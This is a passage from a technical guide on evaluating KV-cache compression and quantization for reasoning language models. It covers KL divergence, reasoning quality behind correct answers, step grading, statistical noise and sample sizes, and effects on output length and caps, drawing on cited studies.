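KL divergence predicted V fairly well, but it predicted f poorly among versions close to the baseline. Over all versions, a higher KL went with a lower average score, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Among versions close to the baseline, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24. When exactly one of two versions solved a programming problem, it was the version with the lower KL on that problem less than half the time.

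So KL is useful for finding versions that are clearly damaged, but not for choosing between two good ones. Each near-baseline group has only 16 or 17 versions, so a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed. Nikolić and colleagues also ran almost all tests with thinking turned off. In the one test with thinking on, a visual version of GSM8K, a lower KL still went with a higher score among the good versions of Qwen (−0.51). They suggest that small deviations can compound in a mathematical solution, whereas many different programs can do the same job. KL may therefore be more informative for long reasoning than their overall result implies, though one test is weak evidence.

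Felicio gives a more extreme example from mathematics. Two methods for removing weights from Gemma-3-4B had the same KL divergence on GSM8K and nearly the same rate of token flips, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) describes a test of whether particular flips do harm in diffusion language models, which can fill in several tokens at once. Many single flips were harmless, but each additional flip at a point where the decoding procedure forced a choice raised the odds of a wrong answer by about 25%. When the quantized model used the full-precision model's choices only at those points, about nine in ten of the broken answers became correct again.

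For ordinary models, an evaluator could do the reverse. They could take a flip found by replay, insert the compressed model's token into the baseline's solution, and have the uncompressed model finish it several times. If it succeeds as often as before, the flip was probably harmless. This test would miss any harm the compressed cache does later, but it would distinguish a change of wording from a wrong plus sign. *Precision on Demand* (2026) points out that numbers and operators carry the arithmetic in GSM8K solutions, so flips in those tokens are a sensible place to start.

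### Right answers without sound reasoning

The final answer can also stay correct while the reasoning gets worse. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (Ai, He and Guo, 2026) looked for this with 11 KV cache compression methods. Ten delete cache entries, and the other, KIVI, quantizes the cache to 2 bits.

The uncompressed model first wrote its full reasoning for each problem. Each method then received the same question and reasoning, and compressed only the cache for the reasoning, after which the model wrote its final response. Differences between methods therefore came from how much of the reasoning the compressed cache preserved. The ten eviction methods kept only 256 tokens, about 2% of the median reasoning length on AIME (11,850 tokens).

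Ai and colleagues used three measures:

- Final-answer accuracy.
- Answer–chain consistency. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning shown with the answer was fully correct. They report how many of the correct answers came with faulty or missing reasoning.
- Perturbation faithfulness. They inserted a false statement such as "The correct answer is 69" at the start, middle or end of the reasoning and checked whether the model kept its original answer.

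In the example with 69, the right answer was 70. The uncompressed model still answered 70, LagKV changed its answer to 69, and HeadKV answered 137. These are some of the results in percent for Qwen3-8B on the 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct answers with unsound reasoning | Answer unchanged by a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 67.4 | 4.3 | 92.8 |
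| KIVI, 2-bit | 67.4 | 4.5 | 90.7 |
| SnapKV | 50.0 | 65.5 | 61.6 |
| R-KV | 49.6 | 58.7 | 57.7 |
| AdaKV | 48.5 | 62.8 | 64.4 |
| StreamingLLM | 20.0 | 23.5 | 22.8 |
| KNorm | 15.2 | 16.9 | 19.6 |

SnapKV had the best accuracy of the eviction methods, but about two thirds of its correct answers came with unsound reasoning. On AIME 2026, the ranking of compression methods by accuracy was nearly the reverse of their ranking by reasoning quality (correlation of −0.95).

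The comparison is partly unfair, because a method like SnapKV that solves only the easiest problems has fewer chances to justify an answer badly. Ai and colleagues therefore also looked only at problems where the baseline's reasoning was sound and both models answered correctly. SnapKV's reasoning was faulty in 64.8% of these cases, KNorm's in 15.4% and KIVI's in 4.2%. In nearly all of SnapKV's faulty cases on AIME, the model had the right answer and wrote an unsupported derivation to fit it.

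The size of the gap depended on the task. On the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA-Diamond, LagKV matched the full cache's accuracy (57.9% against 57.7%), but the share of correct answers with unsound reasoning rose from 42.3% to 90.2%. With KIVI, that share rose to 55.5%. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for clinical calculations, AdaKV lowered accuracy by less than 3 points, but the model kept its answer after a false statement only 69% of the time, compared with 96% with the full cache. On RULER, where the model has to find facts in a long prompt, accuracy itself collapsed for most methods, so the ordinary score already showed the problem.

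The judge seems reliable enough for differences this large, since it agreed with a human on 94.6% of 400 outputs. In one disagreement, a model calculated a body mass index of 18.13 and placed it in the normal range of 18.5 to 24.9. The judge accepted this, but the human did not.

The replay doesn't show how often this happens when the compressed model has to do its own reasoning. The fixed reasoning usually includes the answer, so a method can succeed by preserving the few tokens that state it. (Keeping the end of the text is not enough, judging by StreamingLLM's score.) In ordinary use, the compressed model would have to find the answer first.

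Ai and colleagues tested this on AIME 2026 with a larger cache of 2,048 tokens. The full cache scored 56.7%. SnapKV scored 26.7%, and the judge found no fault with its reasoning on any of the eight problems it solved out of 30. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell from 57.6% with the full cache to 46.0% with SnapKV, but the share of correct answers with unsound reasoning barely changed, from 23.7% to 25.3%. With HeadKV, that share rose to 31.1%. So when compressed models wrote their own reasoning, most of the damage showed up as lower accuracy. The study is strong evidence that eviction can remove the support for an answer without changing the answer, but weaker evidence that accuracy would mislead someone testing a compressed model from start to finish.

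### Grade the reasoning step by step

Grading a whole chain of thought is harder than grading a final response. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, which tests how well models can do it. DeltaBench contains 1,236 long solutions, averaging 4,418 tokens, by QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The researchers divided each solution into sections, 16 on average, and people with graduate degrees marked the faulty ones. Other models then had to find them.

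The best model, GPT-4-turbo, found 57% of the faulty sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 40.8%. Models that read the whole solution at once did worse as solutions got longer. Process reward models, which score one section at a time, were less affected by length but less accurate overall. Calculation errors were the easiest to find and strategy errors the hardest. DeepSeek-R1 did 36% worse on its own solutions than on those of other models, so a model should not grade its own output.

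Such a grader would understate the difference between two compression methods. Suppose a solution has 16 sections and two are faulty. A grader with GPT-4-turbo's figures flags about 3.1 sections, nearly two of them false alarms. If compression raises the number of faulty sections to three, a 50% increase, the grader flags about 3.5, an increase of only 14%.

The models in DeltaBench are now old, and current ones are surely better at locating errors. The judge used by Ai and colleagues did much better, but its task was easier because it was given the right answer and gave one verdict per output instead of locating each error.

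Later results from a different field suggest that grading individual steps remained hard. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,509 steps taken by agents that use tools such as web search. Two human experts labelled the steps independently and agreed 89.1% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet agreed with the final human labels on only 67–72% of steps. Agents' steps can be harder to label than steps in mathematics because a step may be neither right nor wrong.

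The smallest model had the lowest success rate, but a fairly high share of its steps were correct because it gave up early on hard tasks. In mathematical reasoning, a compressed model that stops early could look better in the same way, so the position of the first error is a safer measure than the share of correct steps.

Graders also have to decide how to treat steps that follow correctly from a mistake. Fan and colleagues count them as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. This measures how many steps a mistake affects. To measure how often the model makes new mistakes, graders should count only the step where each mistake starts.

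To compare compression methods, the grader should score their outputs and the baseline's without being shown which method produced each one. A person should check a sample of the grades for each method, since the grader may make more mistakes on one style of writing than on another.

### Machine-checked proofs

Software can check every step of an argument if the model writes it in a formal language such as Lean. The checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results, so a correct guess at the final answer gets no credit without a valid derivation. It checks the last steps of a long proof as strictly as the first, and a confident tone doesn't affect the result.

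But the checker needs a formal statement of the problem. In the dance-class example, the compressed model wrote 20 + 4 + 4 = 28. The arithmetic is correct, but the model mistook the sum for the number of hip-hop dancers. A checker would catch this only if someone had first written down that the three groups add up to 20 and that two of them have 4 members each. The model would then have to prove that the third group has 12. If the formal statement doesn't match the original question, the checker may accept a valid proof of a different claim.

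The model must also be able to write formal proofs. Many small open models used in compression research would probably fail most problems even without compression. This method therefore suits models trained on formal proofs, tested on problems that the uncompressed model solves about half the time.

Even then, the checker verifies only the proof, not the chain of thought that led to it. A compressed model may make several mistakes, notice them and still submit a valid proof. It may also leave much of the work to Lean's automatic commands, which can finish some steps without showing how. To make the test reflect long reasoning, the evaluator should give both versions the same token limit and number of attempts, and prefer theorems that need many separate steps.

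### When these measures should overrule accuracy

A lower KL divergence is no reason to prefer a method that clearly solves fewer problems than another on a suitable long-output test. A method can have low average divergence and still do serious damage, because a few changed tokens can ruin a solution.

Equal accuracy is weaker evidence that a method is lossless. A high KL divergence is a good warning sign. If a method has one but still matches the baseline on GSM8K or a multiple-choice test, the test is probably too easy or too short, and the evaluator should try a harder test with longer outputs before calling the method lossless. The same applies if many more answers change between the baseline and the compressed model than between two runs of the baseline. Such a difference means compression has altered which problems the model can solve, even if the gains and losses cancel out on this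 set.

Sometimes users need the reasoning as well as the answer. A doctor may use a calculated dose only after checking the derivation, and a mathematician usually wants the proof more than the result. For such uses, a correct answer with unsound reasoning should count as a failure, and if two methods are equally accurate, the one that produces more of these failures is worse. This check matters most for eviction methods because they fell much further than KIVI in the replay experiments.

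Other users need the compressed model to give the same outputs as the original, for example because they have already tested the original and don't want to repeat the work. They should count token flips and changed answers directly. Even an improvement in accuracy can be a problem for them, because it means the model's behavior has changed.

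## Decide how many problems and repeats are needed

A 3-point difference between two methods may be due to chance. Chance has a large effect on long-output tests because they have few problems, the model samples tokens at random, and tiny numerical differences grow over thousands of tokens, as compression errors do. Evaluators can estimate this noise in advance and choose enough problems and repeats to detect the drop in score they care about.

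### Where the noise comes from

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured the effect of random sampling by running nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points, most on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. The larger figures are probably the distance between the best and worst runs, although the paper calls them standard deviations, because a score on 30 independent problems can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

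In their repeated runs, several published models gained much less than had been reported. The three Open-RS models are retrained versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with reported gains of 10 to 15 points. Over ten runs on AIME 2024, they scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, and the original scored 28.7%. DeepScaleR, another retrained model, still scored well above the original, at 37.0%.

Changing the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favors likely tokens, also moved accuracy by up to 15 points. Switching evaluation programs lowered one model's score from 22.2% to 17.7% but left another's at 26.6%. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise tuning the temperature for each model. When comparing two ways of running the same model, using the developer's recommended settings for both is simpler.

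Always picking the most likely token removes the random draws, but the scores still vary. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the order in which a computer adds numbers. In the 16-bit format BF16, the numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, so the sum of 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027 depends on the order. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each result rounds back down.

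*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order in which GPU software adds numbers depends partly on how many requests it processes together. Changing the order changes the results only slightly, but that can be enough to change which token the model picks. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%.

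Yuan and colleagues ran four models without random sampling on 12 setups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. These are the standard deviations of accuracy across the setups, in points. FP32 is a 32-bit format with much smaller rounding errors.

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
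| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two reasoning models varied most on AIME, where their outputs are longest. With random sampling turned off, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score varied by 9.15 points, more than the 6.3 points that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured between ten randomly sampled runs. So turning off random sampling doesn't make a score on a long-output test more stable.

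FP32 makes a run repeatable, at about twice the memory and time, but it does not make the comparison more precise, because the compressed model's text still diverges from the baseline's once the two pick different tokens. After that, the compressed model's result on a borderline problem is close to a new random draw, and a run without sampling gives only one draw per problem.

Averaging several sampled runs works better. With 16 runs per setup, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average on AIME 2024 varied by 1.7 points across setups in BF16, and with 64 runs it varied by 0.4. Yuan and colleagues attribute most of this variation to numerical precision, but random sampling alone would produce about as much. With 64 runs, the average even varied more in FP32 than in BF16. Averaging enough runs seems to reduce both numerical and sampling noise.

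Later work confirms that harmless changes, such as a different batch size or numerical precision, alter the text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a prompt for which Qwen3-8B's output changed at token 58 when the software processed eight copies together instead of one, though batches of 32 and 128 copies matched the single run. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* reports different outputs in BF16 and FP16 on 49–100% of prompts across six models. Its proposed remedy, recomputing the last layer in FP32 when the top two tokens have close scores, stopped helping at batches of eight or more.

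Compressing the cache lets the server process more requests at once, so the software may change the batch size when compression is turned on. Evaluators should use the same batch size and hardware with and without compression.

### A published comparison, worked through

Muller and colleagues compared seven compression methods, including their own KVarN, over three runs of each test. These are their scores for Qwen3-4B in percent, with the standard deviation between runs after the ±:

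| Method | Bits per number | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 16 | 61.1 ± 3.1 | 82.6 ± 0.5 |
| KVarN | 2.3 | 60.0 ± 1.1 | 79.2 ± 0.4 |
| QuaRot | 2.3 | 56.7 ± 3.3 | 78.9 ± 0.1 |
| KIVI | 2.3 | 55.5 ± 6.9 | 77.8 ± 0.5 |
| Kitty | 2.4 | 53.3 ± 8.8 | 78.5 ± 0.8 |
| PolarQuant | 3.3 | 52.2 ± 5.8 | 71.1 ± 1.6 |
| TurboQuant | 4.6 | 48.9 ± 1.9 | 77.0 ± 0.9 |
| KVQuant | 2.4 | 40.0 ± 3.3 | 67.5 ± 1.5 |

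On AIME 2024, the uncompressed model got 55 of 90 attempts right, KVarN 54 and KIVI 50. Each attempt is worth 1.1 points in the average, so KVarN's apparent 4.5-point lead over KIVI comes from four attempts, and its small apparent loss against the uncompressed model comes from one. In a single run, each problem is worth 3.3 points.

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. For 90 independent attempts at 60%, it is

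√(0.6 × 0.4 / 90) ≈ 0.052

or about 5 points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is √2 times as large, about 7.3 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so KVarN's advantage over KIVI could be anywhere from −10 to +19 points.

The standard deviations in the table can't replace this calculation, because three runs are too few to estimate one reliably. If the true standard deviation were 5 points for every method, estimates from three runs would usually fall between 0.8 and 9.6, a range that includes every AIME figure in the table. So KVarN's 1.1 and KIVI's 6.9 don't show that KVarN is more consistent. The 1.1 also can't be the standard deviation of three runs that average 18 of 30 problems, which would be either zero or at least 2.7 points. Muller and colleagues must have obtained it some other way, perhaps from more runs.

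The spread between runs also doesn't reflect the choice of problems. If a model always solves the same 18 of the 30 problems, the spread is zero, but its score could easily be different on 30 new problems of the same kind. The standard error from the choice of problems alone would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 30), or 8.9 points.

The 1,500 attempts per method on MATH-500 bring the standard error of a difference down to about 1.5 points. The table gives each difference in points and as a multiple of its standard error. By convention, a multiple of about 2 or more counts as evidence of a real difference.

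| Comparison | AIME 2024 | Standard errors | MATH-500 | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed minus KVarN | 1.1 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Uncompressed minus KIVI | 5.6 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| KVarN minus KIVI | 4.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Both methods' losses on MATH-500 are larger than noise would explain, but KVarN's lead over KIVI is within the noise on both tests. KVarN looked nearly lossless on AIME mainly because AIME has too few problems to reveal a 3-point loss. These calculations treat all attempts as independent, although each problem appears three times. They probably overstate the noise, because both versions attempted the same problems and are likely to fail on the same ones.

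Muller and colleagues' results for Phi-4-14B favor KVarN much more clearly. On MATH-500 it scored 84.8%, against 84.9% for the uncompressed model and 77.0% for QuaRot, the next best method. Its 7.8-point lead over QuaRot is more than five standard errors. KVarN also scored highest among the compression methods on both tests with both models, so it probably beats KIVI on Qwen3-4B, though the Qwen scores alone aren't enough to show it.

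### Compare the methods problem by problem

An evaluator who has the result of every attempt can do much better than this. Suppose the baseline and a compressed version each attempt the same six problems eight times:

| Problem | Baseline, correct of 8 | Compressed, correct of 8 | Difference in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | −12.5 points |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | −25 points |
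| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average difference is −6.25 points. Its standard error comes from the last column alone:

SE = (standard deviation of the differences) / √(number of problems) = 10.5 / √6 ≈ 4.3 points

With six problems, the interval must extend 2.57 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96, so it runs from −17 to +5 points. If the evaluator ignored the pairing and compared the two averages, the standard error would be about 23 points, because the problems differ so much in difficulty. Pairing removes that variation by comparing scores on the same problem.

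This calculation uses the problem as the unit because eight attempts at one problem tend to have similar results, so the 48 attempts by each version are not 48 independent observations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a similar mistake with grouped questions. On one reading test with many questions per passage, treating the questions as independent understated the standard error by a factor of three. For tests that put 35 questions in one response, the evaluator should likewise treat the response as the unit.

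Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two kinds of noise that remain after pairing:

total variance = variance between problems + average variance between attempts at the same problem

Repeating each problem K times divides the variance from sampling by K, but only adding problems reduces the variance from the choice of problems. On MATH-500, with about 1,000 samples per problem, Wang found that the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half that from sampling, so repeats are worthwhile.

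On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of single attempts can detect a difference between two typical models only if it is at least 11 points. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with many attempts per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. A model and its compressed copy are usually more alike than two separate models, so pairing should help at least as much when comparing them.

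The score to compare is the average over attempts. Some papers also report pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts, but this can hide a loss in average accuracy. In *FreeKV*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers per problem on AIME 2024. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 83.3% of the problems at least once both with the full cache and with their method, but its average accuracy was 56.7% with the full cache and 52.9% with their method.

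The complete procedure is short:

1. Give both versions the same problems, prompts, sampling settings, output cap, batch size and hardware.
2. Run each version several times on every problem, with a different seed each time.
3. For each problem, subtract the baseline's success rate from the compressed version's.
4. Report the average difference with its 95% interval, the number of problems and the number of attempts per problem.

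### A sample-size calculation

Miller gives a formula for the number of problems. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

K is the number of attempts per problem, and ω² measures how much the true effect of compression varies between problems. The two σ² terms measure how much single attempts vary around each version's success rate on a problem.

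Suppose the evaluator wants to detect a loss of 3 points (δ = 0.03). Assume that σ² is 0.15 for both versions and that the effect of compression varies between problems with a standard deviation of 10 points, so ω² = 0.01. With four attempts per problem, the formula gives

n = 7.85 × (0.01 + 0.15/4 + 0.15/4) / 0.0009 ≈ 740 problems

The calculation gives 2,700 problems with one attempt each, or 250 problems with 16 attempts each. The first option takes less computing, with 2,700 attempts per version instead of 4,000. But nobody has 2,700 fresh competition problems, so evaluators usually have to use fewer problems and repeat them.

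The formula can also be used to find the smallest difference a test can reliably detect. These are the results, in points, under the same assumptions. The middle row is for the pool of AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026 suggested earlier.

| Problems | 1 attempt each | 3 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 17.0 | 8.7 | 6.2 |
| 93 | 16.2 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
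| 500 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Three runs of one AIME set, the design Muller and colleagues used, would reliably detect only losses of about 17 points or more. Sixteen attempts at each of the 93 pooled problems would reliably detect a loss of 5 points. At about 12,500 tokens per attempt, running that test on both versions takes about 37 million tokens.

The assumed ω² matters most when there are many repeats. If a method sharply lowered accuracy on some problems and didn't affect others, the standard deviation of its effect across problems could be 20 points instead of 10. An evaluation on the 93 problems could then detect only differences of at least 6 points, even with 64 attempts per problem, and further repeats would hardly help. Evaluators can estimate σ² from repeated baseline runs and ω² from a small pilot with both versions.

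In an example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions when there is no sampling noise. He uses ω² = 1/9, but his stated assumptions give ω² = 1/12, which reduces the required number of questions to 727.

### Run the baseline against itself

Running the baseline twice, as suggested earlier for counting changed answers, also shows how noisy the accuracy scores are. The evaluator should do this before testing any compression and analyze the second set of runs as if it came from a new method. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise, and its typical size is the test's noise floor.

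With three attempts per problem on AIME 2024 and σ² = 0.15, the difference between two baseline averages would have a standard deviation of 5.8 points, which is more than KVarN's lead over KIVI. With 16 attempts per problem, it would be 2.5 points. A single pair of averages could be close by luck, so it is better to collect many baseline runs, repeatedly split them into random halves, and compare the halves' averages. If users will run the model on varied hardware, some of the runs should use other batch sizes or GPUs.

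In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct twice on 220 prompts and had another model rate every response from 1 to 7. The average ratings of the two runs differed by 0.05 points, with a 95% interval that included zero. But on 40 difficult mathematics and programming problems, the two runs were both right or both wrong on only 31.

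Kaplan also included strict speculative decoding, which in theory cannot change the output. A model that needs less compute proposes tokens, and the full model accepts or rejects them by a rule that preserves its own probabilities. During development, this check exposed two programming errors that would otherwise have looked like losses in quality. Evaluators of cache compression can similarly run the new method's code with the compression turned off. If the score still falls by more than the noise floor, the code probably has a bug.

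A harmless method will sometimes appear to do harm. On a Llama model, Kaplan's strict speculative decoding scored 0.14 points below the baseline, and the interval for the difference (−0.27 to −0.01) excluded zero. A 95% interval misses the true value about one time in 20, so one such result is not surprising.

A difference within the noise floor also doesn't establish that a method is lossless. Some researchers call a compressed model "statistically lossless" if its score stays within the baseline's variation between runs, but this criterion is easier to meet when the test is noisier. With three runs on AIME 2024, a method that loses 5 points would often meet it.

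Anyone claiming that a method is lossless should first state the largest acceptable loss, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. Kaplan set his limit at 0.3 rating points before the run and used 90% intervals, as is usual for this kind of test. By this standard, a 4-bit version of the Qwen model was equivalent to the original, but a 3-bit version, which lost 0.7 points, was not. Showing this way that a truly lossless method loses less than 3 points takes about 9% more problems than the formula above gives.

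### Tune on one set of problems and report on another

Choosing settings on the test problems makes a method look better than it is. Suppose a developer tries five equally good settings on AIME 2024 with three runs each and reports the best one. Sampling noise alone would make the reported score almost 5 points too high on average. The developer runs the uncompressed baseline with only one setting, so its score isn't inflated in this way.

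In *Minimal-Intervention KV Retention via Set-Conditioned Diversity*, Sun, Harn and colleagues (2026) report that an early test of their eviction method on 50 MATH-500 problems showed a gain of 5.6 points over an existing method. On 200 problems and two models, the gain shrank to between 0.2 and 0.5 points. The researchers now use 50-problem tests only for screening.

For the final version, they divided MATH-500 into 201 problems for tuning and 299 for confirmation. They tried three values of the method's one setting on the first group and fixed the rule for judging success in code. They then ran the chosen value on the second group, with three runs per problem. These are the gains over the existing method in points:

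| Model | Tokens kept in cache | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64 | 1.56 | −0.89 to 4.01 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 128 | 4.79 | 1.67 to 7.92 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64 | 2.23 | 0.56 to 3.90 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 128 | −0.22 | −2.45 to 2.01 |

Making four comparisons raises the odds that at least one looks positive by chance, so Sun and colleagues divided the usual 5% threshold by four. The two middle rows met this stricter threshold. This is good evidence that the method helps in some settings, though the confirmation problems were not entirely new, because the researchers had already run an earlier version of the method on them.

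The same correction matters for any table with many methods. Seven methods form 21 pairs, and at the 5% threshold about one pair would appear to differ even if all seven were equally good. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, applies such corrections to every pair and calculates clustered standard errors and sample sizes.

With AIME, the simplest division is by year, with older contests for tuning and newer ones for the reported results.

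## Count output length, cut-offs and missing answers

A compressed model can solve as many problems as the baseline and still be the worse choice, because it may need many more tokens to solve them. On other problems, it may repeat itself until it hits the output cap. Final-answer accuracy doesn't measure the extra tokens or distinguish an unfinished run from a finished one with a wrong answer.

### What longer outputs do to the saving

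This effect can be large with the eviction method R-KV. In *Fewer Tokens, Smaller Cache*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) used R-KV to shrink the caches of two reasoning models to 25% and ran the models on MATH-500. The last two rows of the table are estimates based on the output lengths.

| | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average output, full cache | 3,269 tokens | 4,410 tokens |
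| Average output, R-KV | 4,538 tokens (+39%) | 7,892 tokens (+79%) |
| Accuracy, full cache → R-KV | 87.8% → 89.0% | 83.8% → 61.0% |
| Final cache size, relative to full cache | 35% | 45% |
| Memory-time, relative to full cache | 48% | 80% |

R-KV keeps a quarter of the Qwen model's cache but makes the average output 1.39 times as long, so at the end of an average output the cache is 0.25 × 1.39 = 35% of the full size it would reach without R-KV. Someone who looked only at the model's accuracy would miss the longer outputs and conclude that R-KV saves 75% of the cache with no drawback.

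A longer output also occupies the memory for longer. *Spend Bytes on Breadth* captures this with memory-time, the number of bytes in the cache added up over all decoding steps. If the cache always holds a share r of the text so far, memory-time grows with the square of the output length L:

relative memory-time = r · (L_compressed / L_baseline)²

For the Qwen model this gives 0.25 × 1.39² ≈ 0.48, so the saving falls from a nominal 75% to 52%. For the Llama model it falls to 20%. These figures are rough because they ignore the prompt and treat every output as average in length.

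Longer outputs also reduce the time saved. Across their six tests, Zhu and colleagues found that R-KV made the Qwen model's outputs 40% longer. The time per token fell by about 38%, but the time per problem fell by only 13%, from 52.6 to 45.6 seconds. For the Llama model, the time per problem fell by 8%.

With 25% of the cache, 399 of the 500 MATH-500 problems had longer outputs than with the full cache, so the increase did not come from a few very long answers. Zhu and colleagues also report that this share stayed above 50% for every cache size from 15% to 40%, but that is weaker evidence. If the model samples its tokens, a second run with the full cache would also be longer than the first on about half of the problems.

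### Does quantization make outputs longer?

Researchers disagree about this. In the abstract of *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues state that quantized models do not write longer outputs. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, call longer reasoning a hidden cost of low precision. They measure it as

inflation = (average length, quantized − average length, baseline) / average length, baseline

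and then average over six tests of mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning. They quantized only the weights. These are some of their results:

| Weights | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 12% | 4% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 8% | 14% |
| 4-bit, plain rounding | 43% | 43% |
| 3-bit, GPTQ | 49% | 19% |
| 3-bit, AWQ | 276% | 33% |

Bit-width explains most of the disagreement. In the body of their paper, Liu, Sun and colleagues report normal lengths with 4-bit weights, with a 4-bit cache, and with everything at 8 bits. With 3-bit weights or everything at 4 bits, outputs got longer, most of all in their smallest model. Both studies therefore found a clear effect under aggressive compression. At 4 bits, Lian and colleagues found that the better methods increased length by 4–14%, which is easy to miss in a chart of average lengths. Plain rounding increased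 length much more, but Liu, Sun and colleagues used AWQ for this comparison.

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* supports this reading with five of the seven models that Liu, Sun and colleagues tested. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's output length stayed close to the baseline with 4-bit weights. With 3-bit weights, its average output on MATH-500 rose from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens using AWQ, but only to 6,800 using GPTQ. Larger models were more resistant in all three studies.

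Output caps explain some of the most extreme figures. Lian and colleagues report that 3-bit AWQ raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average output on a programming test from 13,459 to 61,590 tokens, an increase of 358%. Under the 32,768-token cap that Liu, Sun and colleagues used, the measured increase could not have exceeded 143%. The cap can't explain the 4-bit results on easier tests, where typical outputs are far shorter.

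Small differences may also be noise. Lian and colleagues generated one output per question, always choosing the most likely token, on 30 AIME problems and 100 questions from each of the other tests. They did not run the baseline a second time under slightly different conditions, so it is unclear how much of a 4% increase is due to quantization.

Output length can differ even between models quantized with the same method and bit-width. GPTQ needs sample text to decide how to round the weights. When Lian and colleagues replaced Wikipedia text with the model's own mathematical reasoning, the average output of Qwen3-4B-Thinking at 3 bits dropped from 30,000 to 12,000 tokens, and its average accuracy rose from 28% to 65%.

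There is less evidence about cache quantization. Liu, Sun and colleagues saw no increase in output length with a 4-bit cache, but *Spend Bytes on Breadth* cites a case in which quantizing the cache made R1-Distill-Llama-8B's outputs 5.1 times as long.

Fairly small increases in output length can cancel the gain in speed from 4-bit weights. On BBH, a mixed reasoning test, Lian and colleagues measured 285 seconds with the original Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 292 seconds with 4-bit weights, although software for 4-bit weights typically produces tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

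### The output cap changes the score

Outputs that run long lose accuracy when a cap cuts them off, and the size of the loss depends on how far the cap lies above the usual output length. The table compares published caps with average output lengths. Except in the first row, the averages come from *R-KV* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which measured them for R1-Distill-Llama-8B with a full cache. The caps of 8,192 and 16,384 in the second and fourth rows come from *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same model.

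| Test | Cap | Average output | Cap / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K lists in LongGenBench | 4,096 | 3,600 | 1.1 |
| MATH-500, Du and colleagues | 8,192 | 2,979 | 2.7 |
| MATH-500, Cai and colleagues | 16,384 | 2,979 | 5.5 |
| AIME 2024, Du and colleagues | 16,384 | 15,536 | 1.1 |
| AIME 2024, Cai and colleagues | 32,768 | 15,536 | 2.1 |

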